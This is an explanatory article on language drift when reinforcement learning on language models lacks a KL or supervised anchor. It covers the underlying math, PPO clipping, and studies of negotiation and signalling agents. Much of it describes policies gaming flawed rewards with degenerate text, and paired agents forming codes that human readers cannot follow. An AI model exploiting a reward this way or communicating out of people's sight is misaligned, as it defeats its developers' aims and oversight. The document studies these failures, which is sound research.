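# Language drift and degenerate text when reinforcement learning is not anchored to a pretrained model

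## Reinforcement learning on a language model, and what it means to anchor it

In language drift, a language model's text moves away from natural language as the model trains on a reward. Mild drift produces odd grammar or familiar words used in unfamiliar senses. Extreme drift produces degenerate text, such as repetition, broken syntax or meaningless strings, that still scores highly. Negotiating agents produced such gibberish as early as 2017, and *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes drift as inherent to training on learned human preferences. How far a model drifts depends a good deal on what, if anything, keeps it close to its original way of writing.

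### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program samples a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text y after a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts it might write.

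Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a language model to imitate existing text. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of human writing, and each update raises the probability of the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a smaller set of examples of the behavior developers want, such as questions with good answers.

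In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own texts and learns from their scores instead of copying existing text. RL begins from a pretrained or supervised model, the starting model, whose distribution over texts is also called the prior. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the common term "reference model" for the starting model.

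Suppose a policy that summarizes news writes four summaries of one article. Each sampled and scored summary is a rollout. The scores are 2, 5, 9 and 4, which average 5. The update makes the summary that scored 9 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely. The policy then writes new summaries using its changed probabilities, and the process repeats.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) illustrates the same process with the example of eating pizza with friends after work. The taste is a single reward at the end, and it strengthens the whole chain of thoughts and actions that led to it, such as thinking that the shop is close, reaching for the wallet, and taking a bite. The simplest form of RL on text likewise gives one score to a whole summary, so the update raises the probability of every token in a good summary, including a clumsy phrase that did nothing for the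 score. Over many rollouts, most of these accidental effects cancel out because clumsy phrases also appear in bad summaries. But a feature that correlates with high scores keeps being reinforced, whether or not readers would like it.

The score can come from a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons ("which of these two summaries is better?") to predict which text people would prefer. It can also be a verifiable reward, which comes from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. Agents that talk to each other can earn a reward when they complete a joint task. None of these necessarily measures whether the text is good English. A check on a final answer doesn't, and a reward model may do so indirectly, to the extent that its training comparisons reflected it.

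An anchor is any part of training that holds the policy near the starting model or near human text. Supervised fine-tuning hardly needs a separate one, since every batch consists of text from outside the model. In RL, the policy trains on its own output, so once its English degrades, the next round trains on the degraded English. Korbak and colleagues (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that plain reward maximization is the wrong objective for a language model because it collapses the distribution. If one text scores highest, a policy that writes only that text is optimal. The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward based on the policy's distance from the starting model, though several recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents leave it out.

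### Measuring the distance in nats

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a starting model ρ, and a given prompt x, it is

D(π ‖ ρ) = average of log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], over texts y that the policy writes.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on post-training, gives a practical way to measure the divergence between the policy and the starting model, which is to sample texts from the policy, compute each text's log-probability under both models, and subtract. If the two models assign the same probability to every text, the result is zero. Suppose the starting model answers a question "yes" or "no" half the time each, and training moves the policy to 90% "yes". The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

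When the log ratio is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A text with a log ratio of 1 nat is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. At 10 nats the factor is about 22,000, and at 100 nats it is about 3 followed by 43 zeros.

These figures limit what a policy can do routinely. If every text the policy writes has some feature, and its divergence from the starting model is d nats, then at least a fraction e^(−d) of the starting model's texts must also have that feature. At 10 nats this is at least one text in about 22,000, which an experimenter could find by sampling from the starting model. At 100 nats the guarantee is useless in practice, because nobody could draw enough samples to find a text that rare.

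KL divergence adds up over tokens, however, so a large total does not by itself mean strange text, and the figure means little without the length of the text. If the policy makes each token it writes only about 10% likelier than the starting model would, the log ratio grows by roughly 0.1 nats per token. It reaches 10 nats over a paragraph of 100 tokens and 100 nats over a reasoning trace of 1,000, and a reader might notice nothing strange in either. A reader would easily notice the effect of 100 nats in a ten-word sentence.

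The divergence averages over the policy's texts rather than the starting model's, so it is asymmetric. It rises steeply when the policy writes things the starting model would hardly ever write, but only slightly when the policy stops writing things the starting model would write. For example, if a policy drops texts that made up half of the starting model's probability mass and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is only 0.69 nats. A policy can therefore lose much of its variety while the divergence stays low.

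Researchers also measure the text itself. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in human reference translations, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, common for summaries, measures how much of the wording of a human-written reference appears in the output.

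Perplexity can test for drift in two ways. The first is to measure the perplexity of a separate, frozen language model on the policy's text. High perplexity suggests unnatural writing, but low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, because a language model easily predicts the next repetition of a phrase that has already occurred five times. The second is to measure the policy's own perplexity on human text, as Noukhovitch and colleagues did in an experiment on movie reviews. A rise means that the policy has become worse at predicting how people write.

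### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) introduced the standard division of language drift into types. The study used a guessing game in which a speaker and a listener, both neural networks, see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a scene, and both receive a reward of 1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one. Most of the speakers in the study used a network trained to write English captions for such scenes.

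Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker trained on the reward without an anchor described a scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A milder case read "mike is jenny on the the tent". To measure this drift, Lazaridou and colleagues computed the log-probability of each message under a language model that was not given the pictures. Messages from the original captioning network averaged about −8.6, compared with −442 for the unanchored speaker.

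Semantic drift is a change in the literal meaning of words. "The tent is in the tree" is grammatical, but the speaker that produced it was using "tree" to mean the ground. A plain language model would still give the sentence a fairly normal score. A measure of semantic drift therefore has to use the picture, either by scoring the message with a model that predicts captions from scenes or by measuring its overlap with captions that people wrote for the same scene.

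In pragmatic drift, messages stay grammatical and true, but the speaker and listener come to use them differently than people would. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The listener picked correctly because the two networks had trained together and the phrase had come to carry extra information between them, perhaps the color of the hat or the brightness of the image. Lazaridou and colleagues measure this drift roughly by subtracting human listeners' success from the trained listener's.

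They also tested whether pragmatic drift can occur alone by restricting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and accurate. When RL adjusted only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, the trained listener succeeded in 88% of rounds and people in 92%. When RL also adjusted both agents' vision networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The drop among people is modest, but it occurred while the listener improved, and no check on grammar or truth would have detected it.

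Repetition alone does not establish drift. A language model that has never gone through RL can also fall into loops, typically when the program that draws tokens always takes the most likely one or something close to it. Once a phrase has occurred twice, the model assigns a high probability to a third occurrence, and each repeat makes the next more likely. More random sampling usually breaks the loop without any change to the model's weights. In a policy that has drifted into repetition, training has changed the probabilities themselves, so ordinary random sampling produces the loop too. The captioning network in the guessing game did not loop even when it always took the most likely token, the setting most prone to loops. Given the scene that later drew the "camping" message, it wrote "mike is wearing a hat", which was wrong about Mike but was a normal English sentence.

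### The dispute over exploration

One view holds that RL mostly cannot carry a language model far from its starting point, because it reinforces only what the policy samples. A strategy that never appears in a rollout never receives a reward, however large that reward would have been. Turner gives the example of a person who would find a drug extremely rewarding but never tries it, so the reward never affects their behavior. No realistic learner tries every action even once. The post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* applies similar reasoning to a rescue from a burning house. A model that has learned to carry grandmother out through the front door will generally not blow up the building to get her out faster, unless similar strategies have succeeded for it before.

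RL depends more on its starting model when tasks are long. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Measurements on trained models also suggest that RL depends on its starting model. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared a small reasoning model before and after long RL, with a thousand or more attempts at each question. The trained version solved 48 questions that the starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) report that when a new task can be solved in many ways, RL on a policy's own samples tends to favor solutions with a low KL divergence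 from the starting model.

The opposing view is that RL can produce text the starting model almost never would, and language drift is its evidence. A captioning network would practically never describe a picture by repeating one word, yet after training on a reward it did so. The starting model did not have to produce that text by chance, because each update changes what the policy samples next, and a slightly odd phrase can bring a slightly odder one within reach. A commenter on Buck's 2022 forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* remarked that RL regularly finds sentences 30 or more nats away from the original distribution. Finding such a sentence by sampling from the starting model would take on the order of ten trillion samples. Wu and colleagues themselves point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero,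 and that training can raise a text's probability from negligible to observable. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyzes a mathematical model with three possible actions. In that model, a favorable start can lead the policy to a lower-reward solution first, but with enough training the exact gradient dynamics always end at the action with the highest reward.

Both sides agree that the policy learns only from its own samples. They disagree about how often a series of small changes, each rewarded, leads from ordinary text to something extreme. Such a series exists when the reward rises slightly each time a word is repeated, but not when the policy is rewarded only for producing a complete password.

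## How many small updates add up to a large change

Each RL update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. If the reward consistently favors some feature of the text, the changes accumulate, and without an anchor nothing pulls the policy back toward the pretrained model.

### From one update to many

Most RL algorithms for language models build on REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward J fastest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write this direction, the gradient, as

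∇J = average of r(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x), over texts y that the policy writes.

Here r(x,y) is the score of text y for prompt x, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would make y more likely. The program estimates the average from a batch of rollouts. Most algorithms first subtract the typical score from every score, as in the example of the four summaries. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing the gradient on average.

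The effect of this gradient on a real network is hard to follow, because one change to the weights alters the probabilities of many texts at once. Theorists therefore often study an idealized update that acts on the probabilities directly:

π(t+1) ∝ π(t) · exp(ηr).

Each update multiplies a text's probability by exp(ηr), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here r is the text's reward, and the step size η sets how strongly one update responds to it. With η = 0.1, one update roughly doubles the odds of a summary that scores 9 against one that scores 2, since exp(0.1 × 7) is about 2. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the natural policy gradient algorithm follows exactly this rule when every option has its own adjustable parameter.

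Repeating the update gives

π(1) ∝ π(0) · exp(ηr)
π(2) ∝ π(1) · exp(ηr) ∝ π(0) · exp(2ηr)
π(T) ∝ π(0) · exp(ηTr).

For any two texts y and y′, the rescaling cancels, which leaves

log [π(T)(y) / π(T)(y′)] = log [π(0)(y) / π(0)(y′)] + ηT · [r(y) − r(y′)].

The first term on the right comes from the starting model and stays fixed, while the reward term grows in proportion to the number of updates. If y scores even slightly higher than y′, it eventually becomes the more likely of the two, and the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing with T. Huang and colleagues' formula implies that, in the limit, the policy produces only the highest-scoring texts. Texts that tie for the highest score keep the relative odds they had under the starting model.

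### A worked example

Suppose a flawed reward adds 1 point for every occurrence of some favored token. Each text has 24 tokens, η is 0.1, and the starting model uses the favored token with probability 0.001 at every position. Suppose also that the policy chooses each token independently and that training credits each occurrence separately, although neither holds exactly in a real model.

The sizes are realistic for early work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book excerpts and to write summaries. They used batches of 1,024 for the continuations, which were 24 tokens long, and batches of 512 for the summaries. Their runs used two million rollouts, or about 3,900 batches of 512.

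Each update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the favored token, which start at about −6.9. The token's probability therefore reaches 0.5 after about 69 updates and 0.999 after about 138.

| Updates | Probability of the favored token | KL divergence from the previous policy, per text | KL divergence from the starting model, per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | – | 0 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.002 nats | 1 nat |
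| 69 | 0.50 | 0.03 nats | 66 nats |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.005 nats | 154 nats |
| 138 | 0.999 | 0.0001 nats | 165 nats |

No single update moves the distribution over whole texts by more than about 0.03 nats. The divergences of all 138 updates sum to only about 1.2 nats, yet the final policy is about 165 nats from the starting model. The sum understates the total change because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when steps are small. Ten equal steps in the same direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step, but adding up their separate divergences gives only ten times.

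The log-odds of the favored token rise steadily, but the text seems to change suddenly. After 30 updates, most texts still do not contain it, and after 100, almost every token is the favored token.

Under the starting model, a text made only of the favored token has a probability of 10^−72, so best-of-n sampling would never find one. But the first batch of 512 texts contains about 12 occurrences of the token, scattered among ordinary words, and training can reinforce them immediately. By the end of training, about 98% of texts consist only of that token.

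This depends on the reward giving points for each occurrence of the favored token. If it gave 24 points only to a text made entirely of that token, real training would not begin, just as it would not if the reward were given only for guessing a complete password. The idealized formula would still predict even odds after about 69 updates, because it applies the reward to every possible text, including those the policy never samples.

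The estimate of 69 updates is also optimistic. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the plain gradient for a single choice among several options. The gradient for each option is proportional to the option's current probability, so a token with probability 0.001 gains probability very slowly at first. For a one-token text with the same η and many alternative tokens, reaching even odds would take roughly 10,000 updates. Longer texts give the token more chances per update, and practical optimizers rescale their steps, so a real run could be much faster. The timing is therefore uncertain, but slower updates do not change where the policy ends up.

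### Why a limit on each step is not an anchor

Many RL algorithms limit how far the policy moves from the latest sampling policy in one round of training. Because the sampling policy itself moves from round to round, this limit does not anchor the policy to the pretrained model.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the best-known method meant to limit the size of each update. Its predecessor, TRPO, imposes a trust region, which means that the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update may not exceed a set value. PPO uses a simpler method called clipping. For each sampled token, it divides the token's current probability by its probability when the policy sampled it. With a typical setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the token's probability once this ratio passes 1.2, and decreases once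 it falls below 0.8. At the end of each round, the updated policy becomes the new sampling policy, and every ratio returns to 1.

In the worked example, the favored token's ratio never exceeds about 1.11 in a single update, and no other token's ratio falls below about 0.90. Clipping at 0.2 would therefore not change any of the 138 updates.

Clipping is meant to keep the policy close to the one that generated the current batch, rather than to the pretrained model. PPO makes several passes over each batch, and the batch becomes unreliable for further updates once the policy has changed too much. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy received 0 and the best result received 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping makes training much more stable, but the policy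 can still learn to optimize a flawed reward.

A stricter limit on each update only delays the drift. In the idealized update, halving η doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same policy. Huang and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They prove that an algorithm can stay very close to its latest policy in every round and still approach the highest possible reward, if it resets its reference point each time. For someone trying to preserve natural language, this is a problem, because small updates can add up to a change of any size.

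Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can change, even in one round of updates. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the objective's incentive to change the policy, but the probability ratio and the KL divergence can still grow. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's probability further. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that the KL divergence can be unbounded even when the ratio stays within its limits.

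Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO and still added a separate KL penalty toward the starting model, because they expected incoherent text without one. According to Lambert, the developers of the more recent Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped this penalty but kept controls on the gap between the policy in training and the policy that generated the rollouts. In long tasks with many tool calls, that gap tends to destabilize training before distance from the starting model becomes a problem. However, these controls do not measure how far the model's language has moved since RL began.

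An update rule in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) shows the difference in one line:

π(t+1) ∝ μ^(αη) · π(t)^(1−αη) · exp(ηQ).

Here μ is the starting model, Q is the estimated score, and α is the strength of the anchor. When α is zero, μ drops out, leaving the unanchored update from the worked example. When α is positive, every update also pulls the log-odds slightly back toward their starting values, so their growth levels off.

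### Drift the reward pays for and drift it permits

In the worked example, the odd text scores higher than ordinary text, so training pushes the model toward it. Drift can also occur when the reward ignores wording. An odd text and a fluent text with the same answer then receive the same score, so the reward does nothing to preserve the fluent one. Comparing the scores of an odd text and a fluent paraphrase of it would help to tell the two cases apart.

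Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, give an equation that covers both. For two texts i and j, let z be the log of the ratio of their probabilities. During training,

rate of change of z = (score of i − score of j) − εz,

where ε is the strength of any entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. When the scores differ and ε is zero, z grows steadily, as in the worked example. When the scores are equal, the reward exerts no push in either direction.

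A small difference in score can decide the outcome if it is consistent. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with a checker that made deliberate errors. Accuracy rose when the checker passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it did the reverse. In their mathematical model, errors that leave the checker better than chance slow learning but do not change its end result. A slight but consistent preference for odd wording should similarly shift the model's language over many updates.

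Drift that the reward permits but does not cause must have some other cause, and one is chance. Suppose a policy phrases correct answers in two equally good ways, each half the time. If a batch contains four correct answers, the split between the phrasings is uneven in five cases out of eight, and the update then makes the more frequent phrasing more likely in the next batch. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this process to drawing colored balls from an urn and then adding more balls of the colors drawn. One color can come to dominate the urn even though nothing favored it at the start.

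Theorists disagree about whether one correct text can displace another without chance. Two analyses study GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each rollout's score with the average for a group of rollouts on the same prompt. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that GRPO leaves the odds between two correct texts unchanged on average, so only random variation between batches moves them. Rad and colleagues find that the correct text that was most common at the start systematically comes to dominate. The two analyses disagree because they model the update differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model behaves like the idealized rule, which multiplies the probabilities of equally scored texts by the same factor. In Rad and colleagues' model, as in Mei and colleagues' analysis, the factor is larger for common options than for rare ones.

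A systematic push toward the most common wording and chance variation in the updates would both reduce variety, but neither explains gibberish very well. The push favors text that the starting model already wrote often. Chance variation has no preferred direction, so at first it moves the log-odds roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, which is much slower than a steady push.

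An entropy bonus can move the policy toward unnatural text more directly. Schulman and colleagues include one as an option in PPO to encourage exploration. The term −εz in the equation above pushes every pair of texts toward equal probability, whatever they contain. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^113 different texts of 24 tokens, and nearly all of them are meaningless. The bonus stops z from growing without limit, because z settles at the difference in scores divided by ε, but this final value doesn't depend on the starting model. If a fluent answer and a garbled one get the same score, the bonus eventually makes them equally likely, even if the fluent one was a billion times more likely at the start.

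Shared weights also cause the policy to drift. The derivation treats each text's probability as separately adjustable, but a network uses the same weights for every text. Sharing weights lets the network apply what it learned from one prompt to another, but it also has side effects. If the correct answers in a batch happen to be terse, the update may make the policy terser everywhere, including on prompts where dropping words harms the grammar. This can happen even if the reward does not favor terseness itself.

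A reward can favor one change in wording without constraining others. A per-token penalty, for example, encourages a policy to drop articles but does not affect its choice between two equally short words. A reward for correct final answers constrains wording so little that it sets no limit on drift. Even so, a policy that is free to drift may not drift far. Lambert shows a run in which OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on verifiable rewards for about a million rollouts with no KL penalty. The reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. This pattern would be expected if the reward favored some early changes and then largely stopped favoring one change over another.

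### What stops the process

The idealized update adds the same amount to a token's log-odds every time, but in real training the plain gradient shrinks toward zero as the token's probability approaches 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that a policy could reach complete certainty only if its parameters grew to infinity. This slowdown does little to prevent degenerate text, because it comes after the policy already picks the favored token almost every time.

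Training also stalls when the policy's own samples all score about the same, even if much better texts exist. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the gradient for a prompt has an upper bound proportional to the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. When the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. In three of the seven datasets they examined, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation, and RL raised the reward on those prompts only a little. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that in GRPO, a group of rollouts with identical scores contributes a gradient of zero.

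A lack of variation can therefore block drift at the start. If the favored token in the worked example had a probability of one in a million, it would appear in only about one in 80 batches of 512 texts, so most updates would have no occurrence to reinforce. This protection ends if something else makes the token more common. Razin and colleagues found that a little supervised fine-tuning can restore the missing variation. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let later RL reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

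A policy can also get stuck partway. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model samples the best text at least about one time in six, yet plain REINFORCE drives that text's probability down to an exponentially small value while the average reward rises. Progress then stalls for a very long time, even with exact gradients. Such a stall could leave the policy on ordinary text or on text that has already drifted, depending on which the reward favored early.

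Developers can also limit drift by stopping training early. In the idealized model, stopping after T updates gives the same distribution as training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/(ηT). Knowing when to stop is difficult, because training looks successful to a developer who watches only the reward. In the worked example, the favored token makes up 2% of the text after 30 updates and 96% after 100. The average reward rises throughout and climbs fastest around update 69, when the text is deteriorating fastest.

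## Negotiation and signalling games

The best-known case of language drift comes from Facebook, where researchers trained agents to bargain in English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two players a shared set of five to seven books, hats and balls and asked them to agree on a split. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, but the two valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. They exchanged messages until one marked the deal as done. Each then separately entered the split they believed they had agreed on, and if the entries conflicted, both scored zero.

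The agents first learned from 5,808 dialogues between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. A small recurrent network learned to predict them word by word, from each player's side. Its only training in English came from these negotiations over books, hats and balls. This starting model wrote fluent sentences but gave in too easily.

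Lewis and colleagues then used RL to make the model bargain harder. After each complete conversation between two agents, REINFORCE updated the learning agent using a reward based on the points it had won, not on its use of English.

When both agents learned this way, their language degenerated. Lewis's slides for a talk at Stanford, *Deal of No Deal?*, include lines such as "i can i i everything else". Another begins "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continues like that for about twenty words.

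The researchers responded with two anchors. They trained only one agent and kept its partner as a frozen copy of the supervised model. After every four RL updates, they also made one supervised update on a batch of 16 human dialogues. Each simulated conversation produced one RL update, so the agent trained on about four human dialogues for every simulated one. The supervised updates also used a learning rate five times that of the RL updates.

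The anchored run lasted 4,086 simulated conversations, and the agent's perplexity on human messages in the test set rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this rise may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. In negotiations between the two agents, the RL agent averaged 7.1 points and the supervised agent averaged 4.2.

Against people, the RL agent averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0. The supervised agent had scored 4.7 to 5.8, so RL narrowed the gap but lowered the agent's own score. Its score fell because fewer conversations ended in agreement (67.3%, down from 76.5%). A version that also simulated possible continuations before choosing each message beat people by 4.6 to 4.2, but it reached agreement only 57.2% of the time.

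The agents trained or programmed to maximize their score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner eventually gave in, but people often walked away without a deal. The version that looked ahead also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" before making a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the simulated partner rarely argued back because such openings usually came near the end of the human dialogues. This resembles pragmatic drift, in that the agent uses good English words for their effect on one particular listener.

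### The "secret language" headlines

Facebook's researchers changed the training setup because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and the research continued, according to Kahn's Fortune article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026). The article corrects reports in several newspapers in 2017 that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented their own language. Lewis gave the same reason for the change at the time, telling a reporter that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people" (reprinted in The Independent). Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "unplugging" an AI, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017).

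It is less clear whether the gibberish was a language. Kahn describes it as an efficient shorthand and translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Lewis gives no such translation in the paper or the slides. One line repeats "to me" for about twenty words, which is hardly shorthand when people averaged 7.6 words per turn. The reward did not penalize length, so nothing pushed the agents toward brevity.

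A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like these sometimes still ended in successful deals, according to Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The agents may have learned a shared code, or they may have settled on habitual splits and mostly ignored the words. Changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the deal changed would help distinguish these explanations, but Lewis and colleagues report no such test.

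Similar headlines appeared in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, seemed to ask for private channels. Their language was not drifting through RL because, as Kahn points out, the models had finished training and their weights no longer changed.

### Why two learners drift together

A negotiating agent scores nothing unless its partner enters a matching split, so its reward depends on whether its partner understands it, not on whether anyone else would. If both agents swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball" when writing and reading, they would reach the same deals and earn the same scores. Three words can be assigned to three items in six ways, and twelve words to twelve meanings in about 479 million ways. All of these assignments, including the English one, earn the same reward.

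One agent usually cannot make such a swap alone, because its partner would misread it. Two agents that are both learning can make it in small steps. Suppose one agent happens to write "i want ball ball" for two balls, and the partner enters the right split anyway. The update makes the agent more likely to use the phrase and the partner more likely to read it as two balls. A slightly odder phrase may then succeed in a later conversation. Each change only has to work with the current partner, which is also learning.

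A frozen partner removes this freedom because it still interprets "hat" as people used the word in the training dialogues. An agent that starts writing "ball" for hats therefore gets worse deals.

When agents start with no language, the reward alone does little to favor a human-like code. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two networks from random weights. One saw an object with a color, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, for a total of 64 objects. The other had to find out two of these attributes, such as color and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and receiving a one-symbol answer to each. Both agents received a reward of 1 for a correct final guess and −10 for a wrong one. They trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

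In every version of the game, the agents learned to answer perfectly on the training objects. When both had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols as a serial number for the object. This code failed on new objects, where the pair got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time. Kottur and colleagues then allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way, as the same answer symbol meant different things in different rounds. Success on new objects was 38.5%.

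A more orderly code appeared only when the researchers cut the answer vocabulary to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agent could then no longer tell which round it was in, so each answer had to mean the same thing in both rounds. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. The symbols were still arbitrary, and a person would have needed a codebook to follow the exchange.

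The experiment shows that a perfect score is compatible with many codes, most of them unlike human language. It does not measure drift, because these agents had not started with English. A pretrained agent does start with English, but if its partner is also learning, a reward for mutual understanding does little to keep it using English.

### How far the two anchors hold

Lewis and colleagues did not publish scores for each anchor separately, but later work on the same game provides part of the comparison. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues used the Facebook code with a frozen partner but left out the supervised updates. People chatted with the agents and rated how reasonable their behavior seemed for a human, from 1 to 5. The supervised agent scored 3.8, the RL agent 1.7 and human partners 4.6. The RL agent typically picked an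 offer and then repeated a sentence such as "i need the ball".

The rating reflects tactics as well as language, since a stubborn partner can seem inhuman even in perfect English. But He and colleagues also built a system in which RL chose only the type of move and its content, such as proposing a particular split, while a separate component found suitable wording in human dialogues. RL lowered that system's rating only from 3.2 to 2.8, which suggests that much of the larger drop came from letting RL change the words.

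The choice of reward also mattered. When He and colleagues rewarded equal outcomes instead of the agent's own points, the agent that learned word by word kept a rating of 3.2. Most of its offers were reasonable, partners accepted them at once, and the conversations stayed natural. The same reward did not help in a second game, haggling over goods listed on Craigslist. There the agent was rated 1.8 and used only three different sentences.

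Regular supervised updates do not guarantee varied or natural language either. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, rebuilt the Facebook agent and kept the ratio of four RL updates to one supervised update. The agent's average score against a simulated partner doubled from 3.75 to 7.61, but its perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different messages it used across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. It had learned to insist on the hat and the ball several times, which made the partner give in. The same ratio had kept perplexity below 6 in the original run, so the ratio alone does not determine how far the language drifts.

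Zhao and colleagues' solution was to separate the decision about what to say from the wording. Their network first picks a code made of ten slots, each with one of 20 values, and a decoder then turns the code into a sentence. RL trains the part that picks the code and leaves the decoder unchanged. With no supervised updates during RL, this agent reached a score of 7.27. Its perplexity rose only from 5.35 to 6.14, and its range of messages grew from 58 to 202. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had earlier separated meaning from wording in a similar way, and also found that self-play improved the agent's decisions without making its language drift from human language.

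### Replacing the listener with people

In the guessing game of Lazaridou and colleagues, a person can take the listener's place, which tests more directly whether people still understand a drifting speaker. The researchers collected 400 human guesses for each speaker, using pairs of similar scenes. They mixed messages from several speakers in each session so that nobody could get used to one speaker's habits. The gap between the trained listener's success rate and people's indicates pragmatic drift.

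| Speaker | Success with its trained listener | Success with people | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model without RL | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Trained from scratch on the reward | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| Captioning model with RL, no anchor | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| Captioning model with RL and a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| RL mixed with caption training, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% | 23 |
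| RL mixed with caption training, equal weight | 90% | 69% | 21 |
| Reranker, task score only | 92% | 81% | 11 |
| Reranker, task score and caption probability | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Reranker with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% | −3 |

The speaker trained from scratch did best with its own listener, but people reading its messages could only guess. Training the captioning model with unanchored RL made its messages more useful to the trained listener but less useful to people.

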